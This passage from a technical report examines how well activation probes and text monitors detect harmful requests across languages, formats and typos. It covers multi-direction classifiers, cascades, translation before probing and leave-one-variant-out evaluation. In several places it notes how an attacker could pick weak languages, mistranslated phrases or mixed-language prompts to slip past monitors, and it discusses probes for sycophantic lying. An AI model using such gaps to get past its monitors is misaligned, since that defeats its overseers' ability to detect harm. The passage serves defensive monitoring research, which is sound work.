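If harm directions differ somewhat between languages, a probe can use several of them. Aziz and colleagues built such a classifier in five steps:

1. For each of the ten high-resource languages, compute the difference-of-means direction and scale it to length 1.
2. Stack the ten directions as the rows of a matrix and take its singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the original ten they account for. Keep the first r.
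3. Project each prompt's activation onto these r directions, which turns several thousand numbers into r, and put the r numbers on a common scale.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these numbers, using the high-resource training prompts and any labelled examples from the target language.
5. Choose a threshold from the target-language examples, or from the high-resource ones if there are none.

To illustrate the second step, suppose two languages have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The decomposition first gives (1, 0), the direction they share, and then (0, 1), the direction in which they differ. A probe that keeps both can use the difference between the languages, but one that keeps only the first cannot.

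Ten directions span at most ten dimensions, so with r = 10 the classifier keeps the entire space spanned by the original directions. Examples from the target language change the weights and the threshold, but they don't add a direction. If harm in Amharic had a direction perpendicular to all ten, this classifier could not detect it, however many Amharic examples it received.

The table gives the average F1 in the six low-resource languages, across calibration sets of 0 to 64 examples per class:

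| Model | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 8 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.866 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.680 | 0.690 | 0.713 | 0.722 | 0.720 |

Extra directions helped all three models, but only by 0.03 to 0.04. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.70, because the test set for each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. On average, the Llama classifier with one direction scored below that, and the one with ten directions scored only slightly above it. These averages include the results without any target-language examples, which lower them.

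With 32 examples per class from the target language, the ten-direction classifier recognised about 85% of harmful prompts in Qwen, 91% in Gemma and 68% in Llama. In Amharic, it recognised 84% of harmful prompts in Qwen, while the unmodified model refused only 4%. A repaired probe might therefore catch harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse. These results don't establish whether the probe would be usable, because they don't include false positive rates and the negative examples were easy to tell apart from harmful prompts.

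The extra directions helped less on other collections of prompts. Aziz and colleagues tested the classifiers on IndoSafety and MultiJail with at most one calibration example per class. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts passed. The single direction did best for Qwen and Gemma, reaching 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety in Gemma. Llama did better with the ten-direction classifier, but reached only 0.765 and 0.713. The harmless prompts again came from Alpaca, so part of the accuracy could come from distinguishing Alpaca prompts from those in the other collections, rather than harmless prompts from harmful ones.

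Llama also benefited less from examples in a different low-resource language. Aziz and colleagues added examples from one such language to the training data, then tested the classifier on that language and on the other five:

| Model | F1 in the same language | F1 in the other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

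For Gemma, examples from almost any of the languages would work. For Llama, a developer would probably need examples from each language. Transfer between languages was uneven, and examples from most other languages worked badly for Burmese. The researchers found no pattern by language family or script that would predict which examples would transfer.

### Broader training data

Adding variants to the training data can help in two ways. It leads the probe to put weight on units specific to those variants, and it makes any merged unit more important relative to those specific units. Only the second effect helps with a variant still missing from the data.

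The toy model with variant-specific and merged units illustrates this. Suppose the harmful training examples come equally from k variants, each with its own unit, and all of them also activate a merged unit. A difference-of-means probe gives weight 1/k to each specific unit and weight 1 to the merged unit. The trained variants then score 1 + 1/k, and the threshold midway between 0 and that score is (1 + 1/k)/2. A new variant scores 1, because it activates the merged unit and a specific unit that has no weight. The threshold is also 1 with one training variant, but it falls to 0.55 with ten, which is below the new variant's score. Before the merge, the new variant scores 0 no matter how many other variants the developers add to the training data.

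Truth probes show how well this can work for known variants. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other kind, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie.

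A single linear probe trained on all the kinds of lying together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on one kind. Poor transfer between two variants therefore doesn't mean that one probe can't cover both. But the result doesn't show that the probe would detect a kind of lying missing from its training data. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of several specific ones, in which case there would be no particular reason to expect it to work on other kinds. They recommend the most varied training data possible, but warn that the probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

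Evidence is mixed on whether training on more variants helps a probe detect variants left out of training. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which truth probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised well to new tasks, while probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy. But in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, probes trained on every task except the target failed on the target.

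Further training of the monitored model can also change how well a probe detects a variant. Before the two Llama models were trained as chat assistants, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. After that training, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who updates a model should therefore recheck the probe's coverage, even if the probe's training data hasn't changed.

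*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) has the widest language coverage for harmful requests. It trained a small neural network on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using 2,800 prompts translated into half of 73 languages. Twenty of the 73 were artificial encodings, such as text with shifted letters. In the languages left out of training, accuracy averaged 81.9% over seven test sets. Five of these sets contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall, which was 84% to 87%. On the two that also contain harmless text, accuracy was 71% and 73%, compared with 75% and 77% over all the languages. Training on half the languages thus carried over to the rest with only a small loss, but the false positive rate was probably far too high for a monitor used on its own. The paper doesn't compare this classifier with one trained only on English, so we can't tell how much of the result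 came from training on more languages and how much from the type of classifier or choice of layer.

A few examples from a new format can also appear to fix a probe's failure on that format. When Verma and colleagues hid requests inside Python lists, stacks and strings, a classifier trained only on English had an accuracy close to 50%. Adding fewer than five examples from the new format brought its accuracy close to 100%. However, the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments, so the classifier could have learned to distinguish instructions from comments. Testing it on hard negatives in the same code format would show whether it had.

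### Why ten languages did not help with mixed-language prompts

Broader training data appears to have clearly failed in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They retrained a harmfulness probe on ten languages, including Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba, with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each. They compared it with an English-only probe on 1,000 prompts that mixed English with one of the languages, using the same layer and labels for both probes.

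| Model | English-only AUROC | Ten-language AUROC | Change | Change in a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.488 | 0.483 | −0.005 | +0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.546 | 0.518 | −0.028 | +0.017 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.461 | 0.494 | +0.033 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.516 | 0.491 | −0.025 | −0.019 |
| Average | 0.503 | 0.497 | −0.006 | −0.005 |

The improvement in Mistral is not reliable, since it became a loss of almost the same size when the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger training set. Differences of this size can easily occur by chance, because an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02 on 1,000 prompts, even with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A check on the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave nearly the same result, with AUROC rising from 0.489 to 0.494.

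The English results suggest that language coverage was not the main problem. One tenth of the test prompts were listed as English, so they presumably contained no second language. The English-only probe was close to chance on these too, with AUROCs between 0.474 and 0.576. But elsewhere in the same study, harmfulness probes on these four models separated harmful from harmless English requests with AUROCs of at least 0.95.

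A mismatch between the probe and the labels could explain both results. The probe learned to recognise harmful requests, while the labels came from Llama-Guard, which can judge either requests or answers. Li and colleagues don't state which it judged here. They describe adding harmless requests to two of their other tests but not to this one, so all the requests may have been harmful. If so, the labels would have to describe whether the model's answer was unsafe.

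In one of their examples, Llama refused a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained on the harmfulness of requests scored this exchange 0.998, while a probe trained on the safety of answers scored it 0.069. Both scores were right, because the request was harmful and the answer was safe. If the labels for the mixed-language prompts describe answers, a good harmfulness probe could score close to 0.5 on them, and adding more languages to its training data would not help.

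The experiment is therefore weak evidence against multilingual training, and equally weak evidence that mixing languages defeats harmfulness probes. To test either claim, Li and colleagues would need a mix of harmful and harmless requests, with labels for the requests themselves. They should also confirm that the English-only probe works on the English prompts before measuring what other languages add.

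### One probe per variant

If variants have separate directions, developers can train a probe for each and raise an alarm when any of them fires. The drawback is that every probe has its own chance of a false alarm. If ten probes each flag 1% of harmless text independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

To keep the total at 1%, each probe must have a false positive rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1%. That requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall. The table shows how much, assuming normally distributed scores with equal variance:

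| Number of probes | False positive rate allowed for each | Recall if one probe alone catches 99% | If it catches 90% | If it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 97% | 81% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 94% | 70% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 87% | 53% | 11% |

Mediocre probes become nearly useless, while excellent ones lose little. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If ten probes each have a 0.1% false alarm rate per check and each runs ten times during a conversation, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 9.5%, assuming all the checks are independent.

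Real probes are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers their combined false positive rate. If all ten flagged the same harmless texts, that rate would stay at 1%. Developers can measure the combined rate by running all the probes on a large sample of harmless text, and then set the thresholds together.

Despite this drawback, separate probes can be much better than one linear probe if the variants have separate directions. Suppose ten variants have directions at right angles to one another, with equal random variation along each, and a dedicated probe would catch 90% of its variant at a 1% false positive rate. A single linear probe that treated all ten equally would pick up only 1/√10 of each variant's signal and catch about 12% at the same false positive rate. Ten separate probes with a combined false positive rate of 1% would catch 70%. If all the variants shared one direction,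 the single probe would still catch 90%.

Developers can avoid the extra false alarms if they know which variant a text belongs to. For example, they can identify the text's language first and run only the probe for that language. *SIFT* (2026), a study of verifiers for models' written reasoning, describes a similar option with a separate detector for each setting, which requires the setting to be known at run time. Identifying the variant is practical for languages, although an attacker can mix two of them. No equally simple method identifies an indirect request or a new kind of deception.

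A single non-linear probe could also cover several directions. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms for combinations of numbers in the activation:

score = w₀ + w·z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + higher powers

Here z is the prompt's average activation, and the probe learns the directions uᵣ and their weights λᵣ. Because the values are squared, a large value along one direction can outweigh small values along many, so the probe acts roughly like a set of probes in which any one can raise an alarm. On some models, this improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular categories of harm. The training and test prompts both came from the WildGuardMix collection, so the gain may not extend to new variants.

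To save computation, Oldfield and colleagues' probe can stop after its linear part when that part gives a confident answer. The probe could then miss variants that the additional terms would catch. For example, if the linear part confidently rates a harmful Swahili request as harmless, the probe doesn't compute the terms that could correct the error.

### Reading from another layer

Probes should in principle transfer best from layers where the model has merged its variant-specific signals. Verma and colleagues look for such layers by comparing sentences with their translations. For each layer, they calculate

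U-Score = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences

where similarity is the cosine between the activations of an English sentence and one in another language. This requires translated text but no labels for harm. In Llama-3.3-70B, the highest score was at layer 57 of 81. A classifier there averaged 73.4% accuracy on four test sets of toxic text, compared with 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer.

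These results are a good reason to avoid layers near either end, but they don't show that the U-Score finds the best layer, because Verma and colleagues tested no layers close to 57. A layer can also represent translations similarly without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. Aziz and colleagues trained this kind of classifier on their own data, and their simpler classifiers did about as well or better, especially on Qwen.

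In smaller models, the layers with the strongest harm signal may not be the ones where that signal is most shared across languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found the best predictors of harmful answers mostly in late layers, but in Llama and Gemma, languages shared fewer of these predictors in late layers than in middle layers. Kompella and Mahajan's results for Sarvam-30B also favour middle layers. Aziz and colleagues read from layer 10 of 32 in Llama, 15 of 28 in Qwen and 20 of 42 in Gemma, though they chose these layers for their effect on refusals in high-resource languages.

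Balani and Panda found that later layers worked best for hard negatives, which is evidence against probing the earliest layer possible. But those layers were best for English, and not necessarily for transfer.

This evidence supports testing a range of middle and late layers, since the representations of different languages can separate again after merging. A sensible rule would be to choose the layer where the probe's lowest score across variants is highest, using hard negatives in every variant. Reading a different layer adds almost no computation once the system is running. But with only a few examples per variant, the top score among 30 layers will be partly due to chance, so developers need separate examples to measure how well the probe works at the chosen layer.

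### Training for invariance

Developers can also train a probe to rely on signals that work the same way in every variant. Recent work on *SIFT* does this with verifiers, which have a similar problem when they check reasoning from a new setting. It combines two established methods, invariant risk minimisation and domain-adversarial training. The first looks for features on which the same classifier is the best choice in every training environment. The second adjusts the features so that an added classifier can't use them to identify the environment.

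For a monitoring probe, the environments would be variants such as languages. In the toy model after the merge, training for invariance should move all the weight to the merged unit, because the other units reveal which variant is present. A new variant would then score 1 against a threshold of 0.5. Ordinary training on ten variants already lowers the threshold to 0.55, so invariance would help most when developers have only two or three variants. Before the merge there is no shared unit, and strictly requiring invariance would remove the signals the probe needs, so separate probes would work better.

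Another method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on the worst-performing group rather than the average loss. If 90% of the harmful examples are in English and 10% in Swahili, this stops good performance in English from hiding a failure in Swahili. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the method can't protect a group that is absent from the training data. If a group is very small, the estimate of its loss is noisy and the classifier may overfit to its few examples. A developer with 20 Amharic prompts may get a probe that fits those 20 well and other Amharic prompts badly.

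## What can be changed besides the probe?

Besides changing the probe, developers can train the monitored model to handle more variants with the same units, translate each text into English before applying the probe, or add a second monitor. A second monitor is the most dependable of the three, but only if it also checks cases that the probe classifies as harmless.

### Training the model to merge more variants

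Zhang and colleagues, who located safety neurons by disabling them, also tried training them. They took 802 harmful English requests with safe answers, translated them into other languages, and trained the model to give the safe answers in every language. They updated only the English safety neurons, which hold 0.51% to 0.57% of the model's parameters:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (mask ⊙ gradient)

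The gradient gives the change in each weight that would increase the error fastest. The mask is 1 for weights in English safety neurons and 0 for all others, and ⊙ multiplies the gradient and the mask entry by entry. Since all other weights stay fixed, the model can learn to refuse in Bengali only by changing how the English safety neurons respond to Bengali requests. After training, the other languages shared more safety neurons with English.

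The table shows attack success on MultiJail, averaged over seven languages:

| Model | Before training | English safety neurons | Random neurons | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 8.8% | 19.5% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 2.2% | 13.1% | 3.8% |

The choice of neurons mattered, and so did the translated data. Training the same neurons on English alone raised Gemma's attack success to 23.5%.

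General ability hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma and Qwen on MMLU (exam questions) and MGSM (multilingual maths problems), and no score moved by more than 1.4 points. By contrast, training all of Gemma's parameters cut its MMLU score from 79.0% to 12.9%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so something probably went wrong in that run, which makes it a poor comparison.

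The training also helped in languages it left out, though less. When Zhang and colleagues excluded Bengali from the training, the rate at which attacks on Llama in Bengali succeeded fell from around 70% to 13% on one test set and 15% on the other. With Bengali included, the rates were 0.6% and 6.0%.

Xie and colleagues applied the same idea to their safety kernel, the neurons that six languages share. They froze the model and added small trainable matrices to its feed-forward layers, a method called LoRA. A mask allowed these matrices to change only the kernel's outputs. They also tried other masks:

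| Outputs that training could change | Qwen3-8B attack success | Qwen3-8B MGSM | Llama-3.1-8B attack success | Llama-3.1-8B MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.4% | 56.0% | 26.5% | 47.0% |
| All | 5.5% | 44.4% | 4.7% | 38.1% |
| English safety neurons, as many as in the kernel | 8.3% | 45.0% | 6.8% | 43.9% |
| Safety kernel | 7.5% | 58.0% | 5.3% | 46.1% |
| Safety neurons of any of the six languages | 6.4% | 58.5% | 4.9% | 46.2% |

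The kernel's main advantage over the English neurons was that it preserved the models' maths ability. Adding the language-specific neurons lowered attack success a little further without reducing maths ability, so these results don't show that shared neurons alone are the best target. However, the mask with the added neurons covered six to eleven times as many outputs as the kernel.

It is unclear which study's method works better. On Gemma, Xie and colleagues' method had a lower attack success rate on MultiJail over four languages, 1.4% against 2.8% for Zhang and colleagues' method. On Llama, Xie and colleagues report a near tie at 4.4%, but Zhang and colleagues report 3.4% for their own method.

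Both studies measured refusals and neither tested a probe, so better transfer for probes is only an inference, though a reasonable one. In the toy model, strengthening the merged unit from 0.5 to 2 let a probe trained on variant A detect variant B. But the training might strengthen only the link between recognising harm and refusing. Kompella and Mahajan found that refusal and harm had different directions in Sarvam-30B, so a model could refuse far more often while a harm probe's scores stayed the same.

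To settle this, researchers could fit one English probe before the training and another after it, then compare their recall on Bengali requests, using hard negatives in both languages. They should also check how often the trained model refuses harmless Bengali requests, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

### Translating the text first

If a probe works well in English, developers could translate every request into English and monitor the translation. The monitored model would have to process the translation as well as the original, because the probe reads that model's activations. This extra pass takes fairly little time because the model doesn't have to write an answer. In one set-up that Li and colleagues timed, processing a prompt took about 1.2% as long as generating an answer and judging it. Translating the request probably takes longer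 than the extra pass, since most translation systems write their output token by token.

The best evidence on this approach comes from classifiers that read text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta and two universities, compared English toxicity classifiers working on translations with classifiers working on the original text, using human-written and human-labelled posts and comments in 17 languages. Translation gave the higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages when the original-text classifier had not been trained on similar data, but in only three of seven when it had.

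The first comparison somewhat favours translation, because it compares the best of many translator-classifier combinations with the best of a few direct classifiers. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when both methods used the same fixed multilingual classifier.

Translation helped fixed classifiers more in languages with more web text and better translation systems, where probes already transfer well. But when Llama-3.1-8B judged the text, it was more accurate on translations than on originals in six of seven low-resource languages. This result may be more relevant to probes, because they also depend on how well a general language model processes the text.

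A language model may also refuse to translate harmful text, as Llama-3.1-8B sometimes did. Further training on translation reduced its refusals in every language. That training also improved toxicity detection in 11 of 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones, but could make it worse in low-resource ones. If the model refuses to translate a text, a monitor could flag it for a closer check instead of discarding it.

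The delay from translating prompts seems manageable for short requests. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports a maximum of 56 milliseconds for a system that translates prompts before checking them. However, the system covers only English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, and its claimed accuracy of 99.98% on one test suggests that the test was easy. Translating a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens would take much longer.

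Translation errors are a more serious problem. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation systems can add or hide toxic content, and that meaning is especially likely to change in dialects and mixed-language text. Average translation quality doesn't predict this risk well. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million answers to harmful prompts in ten languages. Overall translation quality had little relationship with how much a prompt's effect differed between languages, but severe mistranslations accounted for many of the extreme cases. An attacker could look for harmful phrases that a particular system translates into harmless ones, then use them repeatedly.

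Even an accurate translation can obscure harm that depends on local context. A translator might replace an insulting nickname for an ethnic group with the group's ordinary name, or keep a reference to a local massacre that the English training data never mentioned. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested models on translated prompts and on prompts that named local groups, institutions and events. The localised prompts exposed safety failures that the translated ones did not. An English probe would need localised examples in its training data, whatever language the user writes in.

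Developers could extend the approach to format and wording by having a language model restate each request in one plain sentence, without code, narrative or irrelevant text. But the model must find a request hidden in a story before it can restate it, and finding the request is already much of the detection task. None of these studies tested whether such rewriting helps a probe.

### Cascades and their limits

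In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks everything and sends some cases to a more expensive one. In the simplest version, the probe sends on the cases it finds suspicious and the second monitor makes the final decision. A harmful exchange then raises an alarm only if both stages flag it:

recall of the cascade = recall of the probe × recall of the second monitor on the cases it receives

Suppose the probe catches 40% of harmful requests in Swahili and the second monitor catches 95% of those the probe passes on. The cascade then catches 38% (0.40 × 0.95). A perfect second monitor would raise this only to 40%, because the other 60% never reach it.

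Results from Kramár and colleagues show how large this loss could be. Their ordinary attention probe caught 12.1% of cyberattack requests hidden in long prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, caught 93.9%. If Gemini had read only the prompts the probe flagged, and their errors were independent, the cascade would have caught about 11.4% of the requests.

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built uses a better probe and two thresholds. The probe dismisses cases below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Its recall is

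share above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × Gemini's recall on that share

The cascade flags requests that score above the upper threshold without consulting the second monitor, so that monitor's mistakes don't cause clear cases to be missed. It costs about one fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every request. But it still misses any variant that scores below the lower threshold. Suppose 10% of harmful Swahili requests scored above the upper threshold, 30% between the two and 60% below the lower one. If the second monitor caught 95% of the middle group, recall would be 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.385.

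McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model, then averaged its scores with the probe's. This often did better than either monitor alone, even when the language model was the weaker one, which suggests that they make different errors. However, half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell where the probe was least certain. In real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the median would be the score of a typical harmless exchange, so developers would need another way to choose which cases to send.

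Li and colleagues report that a cascade kept 99% of the AUROC of its second stage, a pool of text-based judges, while sending on 35% of cases. This figure is no evidence about a rare variant. Suppose the judges have an AUROC of 0.90, and 2% of harmful cases belong to a variant that the cascade ranks no better than chance. If it ranks everything else as well as the judges do, its overall AUROC is

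0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.892

This is still 99% of 0.90. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure recall on unsafe cases. They also chose the probe and the 35% figure using the same data they report the result on, so a new test would probably be less favourable.

### Monitors that don't depend on the probe

If both monitors read everything and either can raise an alarm, a case escapes only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, recall in the Swahili example is 1 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.97. If the probe catches nothing that the second monitor misses, recall is still 0.95. But false alarms add up, as they do with several probes, and the developer has to pay to run the expensive monitor on all traffic.

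Two cheaper arrangements give the second monitor some cases that the probe didn't select:

| Arrangement | Cases the second monitor reads | Recall in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cascade | Those the probe flags | 0.38 |
| Cascade with random sampling | Those the probe flags and 5% of the rest | 0.41 |
| Cascade with a rule for Swahili | Those the probe flags and everything in Swahili | 0.95 |
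| Parallel monitors | Everything | 0.95 to 0.97 |

Random sampling barely raises recall, but it can reveal that the probe is missing a variant. Each harmful Swahili request has a 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.85% chance of being missed by the probe, sampled, and caught by the second monitor. After 100 such requests, the chance that at least one has been caught this way is about 94%. Picking it out from the false alarms is harder. If a million harmless exchanges pass in the same period, the sample will contain about 50,000, and a second monitor with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 500 of those.

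Once developers know a probe is weak in a language, a good option is to send all traffic in that language to the second monitor. If the language accounts for 1% of traffic, this adds at most 1% of the cost of running the second monitor on everything. The system must first recognise the language, as it must when there is a separate probe for each language.

### Do text monitors miss the same languages?

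A second monitor is useful only if it catches what the probe misses. The parallel arrangement has a recall of

probe's recall + (1 − probe's recall) × second monitor's recall on the cases the probe missed

If the second monitor catches only half of the Swahili requests that the probe misses, the two together catch 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70 of them all, well short of 0.97. The two could easily miss the same requests, because the second monitor is usually another language model that has also seen little Swahili in training.

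In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran the most careful test of text monitors across languages. They tested 19 monitors that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and kept the 1,220 actions and their labels the same. Any change in a monitor's verdict beyond random variation must therefore come from the language of the request.

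Translation affected smaller monitors more. Among the nine with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed 1.5% of verdicts on average and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%, after subtracting the changes caused by altering only the spacing. Only monitors with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses of recall. The largest was 7.4 percentage points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. Open monitors with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept their recall but tended to block more harmless actions, up to 5.0 percentage points more in Amharic.

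These losses are much smaller than the drop that Balani and Panda found for probes in Amharic, but the two tasks are very different. The agent's actions stayed in their original form, so the monitors could often recognise a dangerous action without understanding the request. The losses could be greater when the harmful text itself is in Amharic.

The largest models barely changed their verdicts, but this is weak evidence that they understand low-resource languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test Claude Sonnet 5 or GLM 5.2 in Swahili or Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when they removed the user's request, so its stable results in Amharic don't show that it can read Amharic.

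Text monitors can also fail in high-resource languages. *MrGuard* (2025) gives an example of one that flagged a harmful English prompt but missed its Chinese equivalent. On the mixed-language prompts of Li and colleagues, text monitors outperformed probes in nine of twelve comparisons and did about equally well in the other three. However, the text monitors scored the model's answer as well as the prompt, and each probe score could be an average over several probes, some trained to predict refusals or other things instead of harmful requests.

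Some developers now build text monitors for many languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier trained in 13 high-resource languages and intended for 100, so it relies on transfer in the other 87, much as a probe does. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an F1 of 86.1% on a multilingual test set, and warns that English tests can't show whether a monitor works in other languages. A good average over many languages also doesn't show that a monitor works in each of them.

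Developers choosing a second monitor should measure its recall on the harmful cases that their probe misses, separately for each variant. A monitor with a lower average score could be the better choice if it detects harmful Amharic text that the probe misses.

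## How can missed variants be found before deployment?

Developers can find a probe's misses on known variants by testing each variant separately at the threshold they plan to use in deployment. They can only estimate the probe's performance on variants they haven't thought of, mainly by withholding known variants from training and then testing on them. They can also search the model's units for further variants, but this method is less proven.

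### Report recall for each variant

Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests in the variants that make up 95% of harmful traffic, but only 40% in the rest. Its overall recall is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.92

This is a fair description of average traffic, but if a person deliberately chooses a weak variant, the probe's recall is 0.40. If that person sends three such requests and the probe's errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that the probe misses at least one. Pooled AUROC can hide the gap in the same way.

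Even when developers report AUROC for a single variant, it can hide a drop in recall. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, then added about three ordinary typing errors to each test prompt. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious prompts.

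Those errors were mostly near the end of the prompt, where this probe read its activation. A probe that combined all the tokens lost only 0.3 points of recall on the same prompts, but it lost 16.8 points when every second word contained a typo. A new design can detect one variant better and another worse, so developers should compare designs on every variant.

It is hard to guess which variants a monitor will detect poorly. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of text monitors in African languages, found the highest scores in English and calls English-centred results a "deceptive ceiling". But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that 22 of 61 configurations of commercial models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks in English than in low-resource languages.

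False positive rates can also vary between settings. One text monitor that Gao tested flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those set in Slack, a workplace chat service. Both figures come from the same two false alarms, so the Slack rate is very uncertain.

### Withhold each variant in turn

In a leave-one-variant-out test, developers train the probe on every variant except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each variant. A random split instead puts examples of every variant in both the training and test sets, so the probe can score well by using cues specific to those variants, which won't help it detect a new one.

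Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two methods on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, withholding whole datasets:

| Model | AUROC with random splits | AUROC on withheld datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Many of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe can label their prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap.

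The results behind these averages vary widely across datasets and models. When Fomin withheld each dataset from training, the probe on Llama caught 91% of AdvBench prompts but only 43% of HarmBench prompts. For InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents with tools, the detection rate was 99% on Llama and zero on Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for improving performance on new datasets, including domain-adversarial training, but the best raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

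Text classifiers have the same problem. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), accuracy was 100% with a random split and 75.5% when most of the test attacks were of types left out of the training data. About 70% of the test prompts in the random split began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

When developers apply this method to languages and formats, they should keep all translations and rewordings of a request on the same side of the split, or the probe may recognise the request itself. Such overlap is easy to miss. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a published refusal dataset also appeared in its training set. Developers should also choose the threshold without using the withheld variant, since they would have no examples of a variant they hadn't foreseen. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between withheld datasets.

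Withholding related variants together also helps. If developers withhold French but train on Spanish and Italian, the result is weak evidence of how well the probe will work on Amharic. Even with related variants withheld, an attacker can look for something quite different from anything the developers chose to test. The lowest recall on any withheld variant is therefore a better guide to an attacker's chances than the average, though recall on the variant the attacker finds could be lower still.

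### Have speakers write hard negatives

Each variant needs its own hard negatives, because a probe could reach high recall by flagging everything on a dangerous topic. Balani and Panda's English-trained probe seemed to work almost perfectly in Amharic until they used hard negatives. They suggest translating matched harmless prompts or writing new ones in each language.

Writing harmless prompts directly in each language is safer than translating them from English, since a translation can lose the double meaning that made the English prompt harmless. To match a Swahili request about hacking a neighbour's email, for example, a speaker could write "Ninawezaje kulinda akaunti ya barua pepe ya jirani yangu isidukuliwe?" ("How can I protect my neighbour's email account from being hacked?"), which shares most of its words with the harmful request. Before running the probe, developers can check whether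 prompt length or individual words are enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Speakers of each language are also needed to check labels. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 24% (six of 25 responses) for one set of Yoruba prompts. A machine labelled the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the labels. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the human label took precedence whenever it differed from the automatic judge's label. The researchers concluded that human oversight is still necessary, especially for subtle harms.

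### Collect enough examples

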